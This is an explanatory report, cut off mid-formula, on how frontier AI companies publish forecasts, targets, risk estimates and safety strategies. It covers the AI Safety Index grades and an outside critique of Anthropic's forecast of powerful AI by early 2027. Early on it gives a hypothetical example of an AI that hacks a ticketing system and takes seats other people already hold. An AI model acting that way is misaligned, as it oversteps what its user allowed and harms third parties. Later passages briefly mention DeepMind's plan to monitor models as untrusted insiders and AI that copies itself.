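# How frontier AI companies disclose their strategy, forecasts and risk estimates

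## What an AI company can disclose, and how to judge it

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX) are American; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London; Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese. These companies see their own models before anyone else does, and their leaders have views, sometimes alarming ones, about what the next models will do. Laws have begun to require the companies to publish some of this information, but they can choose whether to publish most of it, and their choices differ widely. Some publish measurements from inside their research teams and predictions with dates. The public lacks even basic facts about xAI. According to an article on the site of the advocacy group Encode, critics have asked SpaceX to tell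 investors whether xAI intends to keep building frontier models.

The companies' publications often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind page, defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Other companies define it differently, and Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

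Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Dragan and colleagues give an example of misalignment in which a user asks an AI to book cinema tickets. The AI gets them by hacking into the ticketing system and taking seats that other people already hold, a method the user would never have chosen.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the most advanced stage of that process, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that stage. Fortune (2026) defines the term more loosely, as AI models building the next generation with little human intervention. A company can report "progress toward" recursive self-improvement for years under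 either definition, so it matters which one the company means.

### Four kinds of statement

A forecast is a statement of what a company expects to happen. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A target is a result that a company says it is working to bring about by a certain date. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A risk estimate puts a likelihood or a severity on harm from AI. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios recalled in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A strategy statement is a company's public account of why it builds advanced AI and how it means to do so safely. Google DeepMind's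 includes a plan to identify dangerous capabilities, such as those useful in cyberattacks, and restrict access to them.

Forecasts, targets, strategies and risk estimates can each go wrong in different ways. A forecast is wrong if the event does not happen. A missed target may only mean that the company moved staff or computing power to something else. The company also has some control over whether it meets a target, and more if it measures the result itself. Fortune, for example, wrote that OpenAI had met an earlier target "according to its own metrics". A strategy can fail because the company never carried it out, or because it didn't work. Risk estimates are the hardest to prove wrong, since a 25% chance of disaster is consistent with a disaster either happening or not happening.

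In practice, the kinds of disclosure can be hard to tell apart. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says it is unclear how far OpenAI's 2028 date is a prediction and how far it is an ambitious goal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had presented such dates as internal goals but also warned that the company might be quite wrong about them, which people usually say of a prediction.

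### Who is speaking

Google DeepMind has given at least three versions of its view on AGI. Dragan and colleagues write on the company's page that AGI "could be here within the coming years". In the research paper that the page introduced, the company's researchers found it "plausible" that powerful AI systems would arrive by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, said in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. The interview is the most definite of the three and the company's page is the least, so anyone who wants to hold Google DeepMind to a date has to quote the interview.

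Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a still more exact forecast in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his own newsletter (Clark, 2026). He put the chance that a frontier model will be able to train its successor on its own by the end of 2028 at about 60%, and the chance of it in 2027 at 30%. These are his personal estimates, and Anthropic is not committed to them. He also reasoned mainly from public information, so readers learned what a well-placed person believes but very little about what Anthropic's internal data show.

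Employees' personal statements are tied even more loosely to the company. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Two colleagues who were staying backed some of what Coxon had written, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a team there, posted "in a personal capacity". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. Posts like these are good evidence of what informed insiders think, but they don't commit Anthropic to anything. It could behave as though the risk were 1% without breaking a promise.

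Personal statements are not always clearly separate from official ones. When Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic, he wrote in a post that he spoke only for himself, and that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

### Six tests

How much weight a statement can bear depends on the answers to six questions.

1. Does it have a date? Until a deadline passes, nobody can call the statement wrong.
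2. Has someone operationalised it? To operationalise a claim is to define it so exactly that people who disagree about it can agree on whether it came true.
3. Does it carry a probability? Redwood Research reads "we expect" as more than 50% and "could" as perhaps 25%, but those are a reader's guesses.
4. Can outsiders attribute it to the company, or only to a person who works there?
5. Can outsiders check it? A company may keep its strongest system in-house, and then the evidence stays in-house too, at least for a while.
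6. Does the speaker come back to it afterwards, and admit a miss?

OpenAI's forecast about discoveries is plainly the company's own, and half of it has a date. The other half, "in 2028 and beyond", has no end date, and OpenAI does not define "very small" or "more significant". Clark's forecast does well on the first three tests and fails the fourth. He also partly addressed the sixth in advance by writing that if the event has not happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current way of building AI has some fundamental deficiency.

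The forecast "AGI could come within a few years" can't be proved wrong. According to Fortune (2023), Hassabis told a conference in May 2023 that AGI could be a few years away, "maybe within a decade". Nothing could contradict that before 2033, and even if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the statement won't have been wrong, because it says only that AGI could arrive.

The date is the easiest part to repair. Google DeepMind's researchers mentioned 2030, but "by 2030" leaves a year's doubt about whether 2030 itself counts, so the deadline had better be 31 December 2030. The definition takes more work, because "most cognitive tasks" leaves open which tasks, what share of them, and which humans. Redwood Research met the same difficulty with Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, and dealt with it by asking what kinds of work such a system could take over completely. It put most weight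 on AI research itself, since employees of an AI company could tell fairly easily whether that had happened. For AGI one could fix in advance a list of 200 tasks that people do at a computer, spread over 20 occupations, and set a pass mark. Then "could" has to become a number, which only the speaker can supply, and somebody outside the company has to be the judge. The result might read:

> The company estimates a 50% chance that, by 31 December 2030, at least one AI system will complete 180 of these 200 tasks without human help, and that professionals in each occupation will rate its work as no worse than a typical colleague's. An outside panel with access to unreleased models will decide whether this has happened, and the company will publish the panel's decision within a month.

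The sentence is clumsy and covers less than most people want to know, since a system might pass the test and still seem short of AGI to many observers. But the claim is specific enough that the speaker could turn out to be right.

### Scoring the forecast

Once a forecast has a probability and a clear outcome, the Brier score measures how good it was. For a single event the score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Clark's 60% for the end of 2028 will score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if he is right and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if he isn't. A bolder 90% would score 0.01 or 0.81.

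Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, their expected score, based on that belief, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Exaggerating the chance to impress investors, or understating it to calm regulators, makes the expected score worse.

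Redwood Research points out, though, that a well-judged 50% forecast has a substantial chance of failing, so a single miss should not much change anyone's opinion of the forecaster. A track record needs many forecasts, including some that come due soon. Redwood Research asks AI companies for intermediate predictions that outsiders can check before the main forecast comes due.

The method also doesn't work for forecasts of extinction. If extinction doesn't happen, someone who said 10% scores 0.01 and someone who said 1% scores 0.0001, a tiny difference even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. If it does happen, nobody is left to score the forecasts. Outsiders can judge such estimates only by the reasons behind them and by the same people's record on shorter-term forecasts.

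### Why outsiders ask, and why companies hold back

People outside the companies want time to prepare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the big labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so their staff are often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can see. Some facts can only come from the companies. For example, outsiders could not have worked out that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026 if Anthropic had not published the figure.

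The companies themselves argue for disclosure on policy grounds. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that because views differ on whether AI could be catastrophic, published safety policies and test results would help lawmakers decide whether they need to regulate further. OpenAI argues that people also need to know how AI is speeding up research inside the labs, because democratic control of AI requires an informed public debate. It wants a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

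Disclosure also lets outsiders compare a company's statements and find inconsistencies. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* gives an example from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses labs' safety efforts. He compared Amodei's prediction of AGI by 2026 with Anthropic's security plans and found no plan to reach by then the security that AGI would require.

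But companies also have secrets to protect. OpenAI promises to stay open about its progress while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information", but does not say where the balance lies. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of what made research faster would help rivals speed up their own, and a description of a weak safeguard would help anyone trying to get past it. The problem is who decides what stays secret. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who had just spent months on a public account of the risk of losing control of AI, complains that outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. The essay proposes publishing all of the research, which would make rules for alignment much easier to write and enforce but would also show every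 rival how to make its research faster.

The risk of lawsuits gives companies another reason to be cautious about what they disclose. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit rests on fears that the companies' own leaders had voiced, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Companies can also be sued over what they withhold. Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state sued both OpenAI and Altman and accuses the company of concealing serious risks.

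Coxon described Anthropic's staff as locked in a race to get there first, on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. A company that thinks this way has another reason to hide how fast it is moving, because a rival who found out might speed up. But secrecy can also speed up the race. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon spoke of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Such paranoia can help justify pressing ahead, and labs seem unlikely to become less suspicious of each other by knowing less.

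### Whether it is all marketing

Many people see these forecasts and warnings as advertising. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 for telling an unsettling story about the model while leaving out the human prompts and interventions that had contributed to its behavior. System cards are the documents in which companies describe a new model's training and failures. AlgorithmWatch, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects a political motive, because talk of future catastrophe distracts politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and lets the companies argue that only they can control the technology.

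The usual reply is that no marketer would advertise extinction. AlgorithmWatch itself gives this some support by conceding that the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. Coxon's case also fits the reply. Coxon wrote in the resignation post that the warning was no marketing stunt, and left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, though Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a different answer. It says that executives may well exploit talk of danger, but that this has no bearing on how smart machines would behave, and that researchers were raising the alarm years before these companies existed.

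The reply about extinction is a fair defence of risk estimates, because it would be odd for a company to tell customers that its technology may kill them. It works poorly for forecasts. The claim that AI will soon do the work of a business's best people may alarm employees, but it appeals to investors, so a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to make it whether or not it is true. If the company attached a date, a definition and a probability to the claim, it would at least risk being publicly wrong.

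## The AI Safety Index: which companies publish a strategy and which do not

The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of AI companies' safety disclosures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes it. For each edition, a panel of outside experts grades the companies from A+ to F. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). No company has scored above a C+ in any edition.

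### From evidence to grade

The institute's staff begin with a list of indicators, each covering one practice, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws in its models. The 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will apply. Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control.

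Staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey about practices that companies seldom disclose, such as how they treat whistleblowers and monitor the AI they use in-house. Seven reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator.

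The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F. The average of the reviewers' grades is the domain score, and the average of the six domain scores is the overall score:

overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6

Each domain counts equally, so the four indicators of existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten of information sharing. The institute appears to round down when it converts the overall score back into a letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B-, making it the only company above a C+.

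The table shows the 2026 results alongside those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ | Yes |
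| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | No |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | F | No |

In the index's first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. The three leaders improved during 2025 and have changed little since. In 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

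### Weaker pledges, higher grades

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems came close to a danger threshold. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* led with this finding.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of successive versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework shows a weakening commitment to pause. In the first version, the company wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development". In the second, its response "may involve" doing so, and since version 3.0 there has been no such commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" at its framework's highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". OpenAI still promises to halt work on a model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but it may adjust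 its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. Since February 2026, it has promised only to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, Meta's rose from D+ to C-, and OpenAI's stayed at C+. Only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Most grades held or rose even though one reviewer wrote in the July edition that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The new frameworks are more detailed than the old ones, and reviewers praised Anthropic's for its definitions, thresholds and analysis of threats. The added detail apparently outweighed the lost promise in the grading.

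Some of the retreat that the Future of Life Institute reported as new in 2026 had already happened in 2025. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its own in September, both before the index's December edition. In that edition, the institute overlooked some of what had changed. It still described OpenAI's revised framework as a commitment to pause, and it listed the additions to Google DeepMind's framework but not the removals.

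### What counts as a strategy

One of the four existential safety indicators is about strategy. Under it, the Future of Life Institute expects a company to have a detailed research agenda that is "highly likely to solve" the problems of alignment and control, clear criteria for halting development, and protections against insiders who might use the system to seize power.

The Future of Life Institute also checks whether a company's strategy includes the company's own estimate of its chance of success. In July 2025 it found that none of the seven companies it then covered had presented such a strategy. In a comment on the December edition, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a member of the panel, asked companies for proof that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compared with the requirements for nuclear reactors.

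The 2026 edition doesn't change the finding. The institute now looks for a plan with limits on the risk that control or alignment fails, a slightly different criterion from a stated chance of success, and it found no such plan at any of the nine companies. A chief executive's personal estimate is not a substitute for one. Amodei's 25%, for example, covers everything that might go badly with AI at any company, so it doesn't measure how likely Anthropic's own safeguards are to fail.

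In 2025 the companies differed widely in how much they had written about their strategies. The Future of Life Institute counted about 80,000 words in a technical report by Google DeepMind's safety researchers. The researchers propose two lines of defence. The first is training the model not to pursue goals its developers never intended. The second, in case the first fails, is treating the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and having other AI systems monitor it. They call this a roadmap rather than a solution, and they exclude superintelligence and strong recursive self-improvement, the developments that worry people most.

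Anthropic had four relevant documents totaling about 26,000 words, and OpenAI's main statement on safety and alignment was about 3,000 words long. The institute found nothing for DeepSeek. It found no official document from Zhipu AI, only a news report from May 2024 in which an executive predicted that AGI would reach the level of an ordinary person within five to ten years.

In 2026 the institute again wrote that it had found no explicit strategy explaining how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would ensure control of AGI. In the survey, however, OpenAI and Meta said they had a public plan for keeping the AGI they are trying to build controllable, safe and beneficial, and Anthropic and Z.ai said they had an internal one. OpenAI linked to a page of principles and Meta to its safety framework. Anthropic linked to a compliance framework that it has published, although it had described its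 plan as internal.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a plan. The institute wants a plan that would probably work, while the companies offer principles, research agendas and rules for testing. If a public statement of aims and approach is enough to count as a strategy, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Meta and xAI have published rules for handling dangerous models but much less about AGI itself. Z.ai says it keeps its strategy private, and the institute found nothing from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

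The grade for existential safety is a poor guide to whether a company publishes a strategy, because the domain also covers in-house monitoring, safety research and help for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant research publications since 2023 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other companies. According to the institute, the top three companies, including Anthropic with a D+, scored above the rest only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers.

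### Who talks about extreme risks

The information sharing domain has a separate indicator for extreme-risk transparency and engagement. The institute examines whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how often, how specifically and how prominently they do so. It rates Anthropic's leaders among the most consistent and finds that Altman has grown more optimistic over the years. At Google, Hassabis regularly discusses extreme risks, but chief executive Sundar Pichai said in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

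Meta used to say little about such risks. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are safer than closed ones because more people can examine them and no single company holds all the power. A year later, in a post on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The safety framework that Meta published in April 2026 adds loss of control to the risks it covers. It also mentions AI that copies itself or acquires resources on its own, but includes no binding commitment to test for this. Meta promises a report on risks and safeguards with each major release, and a document setting out how its models should behave, including that they accept being shut down. It had not published that document by the time the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence.

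xAI's chief executive talks about extreme risks far more than xAI does. Musk told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", while the company's own communications do not discuss the subject. Its risk management framework, from August 2025, does have numerical thresholds for a few critical risks. The company also says there that it intends to publish information on how it uses AI internally, and a survey of its employees about important future developments in AI. Such a survey would be a rare thing, a set of staff forecasts released by the company itself. But the institute found no sign of further work on xAI's strategy and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI is more open than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta in one respect, because it publishes many of its system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a chatbot. It began doing so after unauthorised changes to them in 2025,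 one of which led its chatbot Grok to make racially charged statements.

Mistral's position is clear and the opposite of Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and thinks the bigger danger in the near future is AI's influence on how people think and vote. He also says he doesn't believe in AGI and compares talk of it to religion. His views explain why Mistral has no plan for AGI, but not why it hasn't published a safety framework, which it promised to do when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

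DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and the institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to deal with the media without approval. The company's few public comments come from employees. At a state-backed conference in 2025, the researcher Chen Deli was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. Chen expected the end of human work to shake society "to its core". Alibaba Cloud's leaders rarely discuss the subject.

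Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only head of the nine companies to have signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Yet Z.ai has not published its strategy for existential risk, so outsiders can't judge how good it is. In 2025 the company told the institute that it was still developing one. By 2026 it had a strategy but was keeping it internal because the field was changing so fast and so much remained uncertain.

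Chinese companies that publish little can still disclose a good deal to the state, because national rules require them to register their algorithms and pass security assessments before launching a service. The institute concedes that these rules may partly explain why Chinese developers make so few voluntary commitments. In 2025 it also warned that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower their scores.

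### How much weight the grades can bear

Length alone does not earn a good grade. Google DeepMind received a D- for existential safety in July 2025, below Anthropic's D, despite its 80,000 words. Detail does seem to help, judging by the grades for safety frameworks. Accuracy hardly affects the grades. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. None of its indicators covers forecasts or whether earlier ones came true. Forecasts appear only as quotations in the evidence, such as Altman's remark that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. One indicator rewards leaders for frequent, specific warnings, so it would count against Mensch even if events proved him right.

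Declining the survey seems to lower a company's grade very little. The Future of Life Institute reported that in July 2025 Anthropic came first, with an A- for information sharing, without answering the survey, whereas xAI and Zhipu AI answered it and got overall grades of D and F. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If every reviewer weighted those ten equally, answering would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, so the gap between the best and worst marks for it would change that score by about 0.07 points.

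Missing answers might also lower a company's grades indirectly, by leaving reviewers with less evidence. The grades of three companies show no sign of this, though so small a sample is weak evidence. xAI answered the survey for December 2025 but not for July 2026, Z.ai answered both times, and DeepSeek answered neither time. All three fell from D to F for governance. For information sharing, xAI fell from C to D, Z.ai from C- to D, and DeepSeek from C- to D-.

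The institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far they agree. It mentions one disagreement, over the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where some reviewers found little to assess and others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. If one of the k reviewers grading a domain lowers a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score falls by 1/(6k). With five reviewers that is about 0.03, the amount by which OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C (though the institute's own text still gives it a C+ in places). Two reviewers had also left the panel since the previous edition and one had joined, so changes of a few hundredths are best ignored. xAI's loss of 0.52 is too large to be explained by one reviewer's change of mind, but the two indicators the institute had added, on safety incidents and military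 use, may have contributed.

As Axios pointed out, the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its fears. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said on the release of the 2026 edition that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of the advocacy group Encode. The open letter that Z.ai's chief executive signed came from the institute, and signing it counts as an indicator, so companies can earn credit for agreeing with the body that grades them.

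This is a good reason to distrust the general level of the grades, since a less worried panel might well have given more Bs, but it is less of a reason to distrust the ranking. The institute wants to stop the race to superintelligence and calls Anthropic arguably the leading driver of that race, yet Anthropic still came first. The bias probably hurts Mistral most, because its leader most openly rejects the institute's view of the danger. Mistral said in a statement to Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral may be partly right, although the institute does credit open models with giving outside researchers deep access. But Meta published a safety framework while it was still releasing its models openly, and Mistral could do the same.

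The evidence behind the index is more useful than the letter grades for holding a company to its commitments. The institute publishes the material it gave the reviewers, with links to the originals, so a reader who distrusts the reviewers can look up what Google DeepMind, for example, used to promise.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the Future of Life Institute lists among earlier efforts of this kind, has a narrower subject. Its October 2023 and May 2024 editions scored developers on 100 indicators covering the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model's properties, and its distribution and use. None of the indicators covers forecasts, such as what a developer expects its next model to do.

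## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research knew of only one AI company with an official timeline for AGI, Anthropic. The company had written in March of that year that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and Jack Clark had confirmed in September that this was still roughly its view. Apart from Clark and Dario Amodei, Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon. As of December 2026 the forecast is unresolved, and on a generous reading of "early 2027" it has about seven months left.

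### How "could" became "will"

The date goes back to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what AI might do for medicine, poverty and government if all goes well. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. He then set timing aside and discussed the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

Five months later, Anthropic responded to a request from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for advice on a national AI plan. In the submission, dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the first page, it wrote more firmly that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. It was also firmer about the earlier date on the web page announcing the submission, where it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems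 will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which was less definite.

The three verbs imply very different odds. Greenblatt reads "we expect" as more than 50%, "could" as perhaps 25%, and the sentence about the Administration as perhaps 80% by January 2029. For his analysis, he assumed that Anthropic meant about 50% for early 2027. The wordings don't contradict each other, since someone who gives 80% for 2029 might give anything from 25% to 60% for the middle of 2027. But they would let Anthropic quote the web page if powerful AI arrives on time and the submission if it doesn't. The differences are probably due to careless drafting. The sentence about the Administration would be the hardest to explain away if it proved wrong, because it combines "will" with a fixed end date, but it could still come true if the earlier forecast fails.

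The forecast also supported Anthropic's requests to the government, which were to test AI models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips and aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. All three are more urgent if powerful AI is near. In making the case for more power, Anthropic predicted that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. That prediction is more exact than the one about powerful AI, and anyone with access to the clusters' electricity bills could check it.

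### What would count as powerful AI

Amodei's essay gives powerful AI six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It can use everything that a person working at a computer uses, such as text, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
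3. It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. Its developer can run millions of copies on the computers that trained it, and each works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or together, like human colleagues.

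Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic kept the phrase in its submission but listed only four properties, and set a lower bar for some of them. In the submission, the AI need only match Nobel laureates, and it must be able to use a computer's interfaces but need not outdo the best humans at it. The list omits the millions of copies and the speed. Greenblatt considers the two descriptions pretty similar, and for most purposes they are, but a single brilliant system that ran slowly and at enormous cost could meet the submission's description and fall well short of the essay's.

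Greenblatt also noticed that the third property is ambiguous. "Hours, days, or weeks" could mean the time the task would take a person or the time the AI spends on it. For an AI that works at ten times human speed, the two readings differ by a factor of ten, because it does ten weeks of human work in one week.

### Greenblatt's test

Under Greenblatt's test, powerful AI should be able to take over AI research, as well as most of the scientific research and the vast majority of the white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. In AI research, AIs would have to be able to advance the field without human help at least as fast as human researchers would. In scientific research, they would have to be able to do nearly all the remote work of any one company or laboratory in most of the relevant fields, but not of every company and laboratory at once. For white-collar jobs, he guessed that there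 would be enough copies of the AIs to do more than a quarter of America's remote work, if somebody chose to use them for that.

Greenblatt will count the forecast as clearly false if AIs obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027. He thinks "early 2027" ends in April, but added two months to be charitable. The forecast doesn't require a public release, so a company could fulfil it in secret, though Greenblatt expects strong evidence would come out soon afterwards.

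He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, but he thinks AI at least this capable is more likely than not within ten years. He also thinks that society is massively underprepared for it and that even a 6% chance is very concerning. He gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

### The milestones Anthropic did not give

If Anthropic is right, people need to know well before July 2027. Greenblatt therefore looked for predictions about earlier dates that would show whether progress was matching the forecast. He found only Amodei's remarks about AI writing code, so he made a set of milestones on Anthropic's behalf.

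He assumed smooth progress, with powerful AI completing its training at the start of March 2027, and took the order of events from *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The scenario reaches the equivalent of powerful AI in September 2027. Greenblatt judged that real AI in October 2025 was where the scenario had put it in June 2025. Twenty-seven months of scenario therefore had to fit into 17 months of real time, and he shortened each step to about 60% of its length:

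(27 − 10) / 27 ≈ 0.6

The table shows the result. The speed-up is how much faster engineers would have to think, type and talk to give the company the same benefit.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AIs can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Half of the tasks that take an engineer 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
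| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's row for March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AIs completing tasks that take nearly a day. He wrote that if this happened, Anthropic should admit it had been wrong. If June 2026 matched the table instead, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027, but only to about 15%.

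These milestones come from a critic, and Anthropic has not endorsed them. A company that expected a sudden jump in early 2027 could miss every one and still be right, but it would have had little basis for naming the date two years in advance.

### The argument from trends

Greenblatt doubted the forecast mainly because of models' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure in the same month as Anthropic's submission and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. From this trend, METR projected that AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks within five years, whereas Anthropic expected far more capable AI in less than two.

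If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

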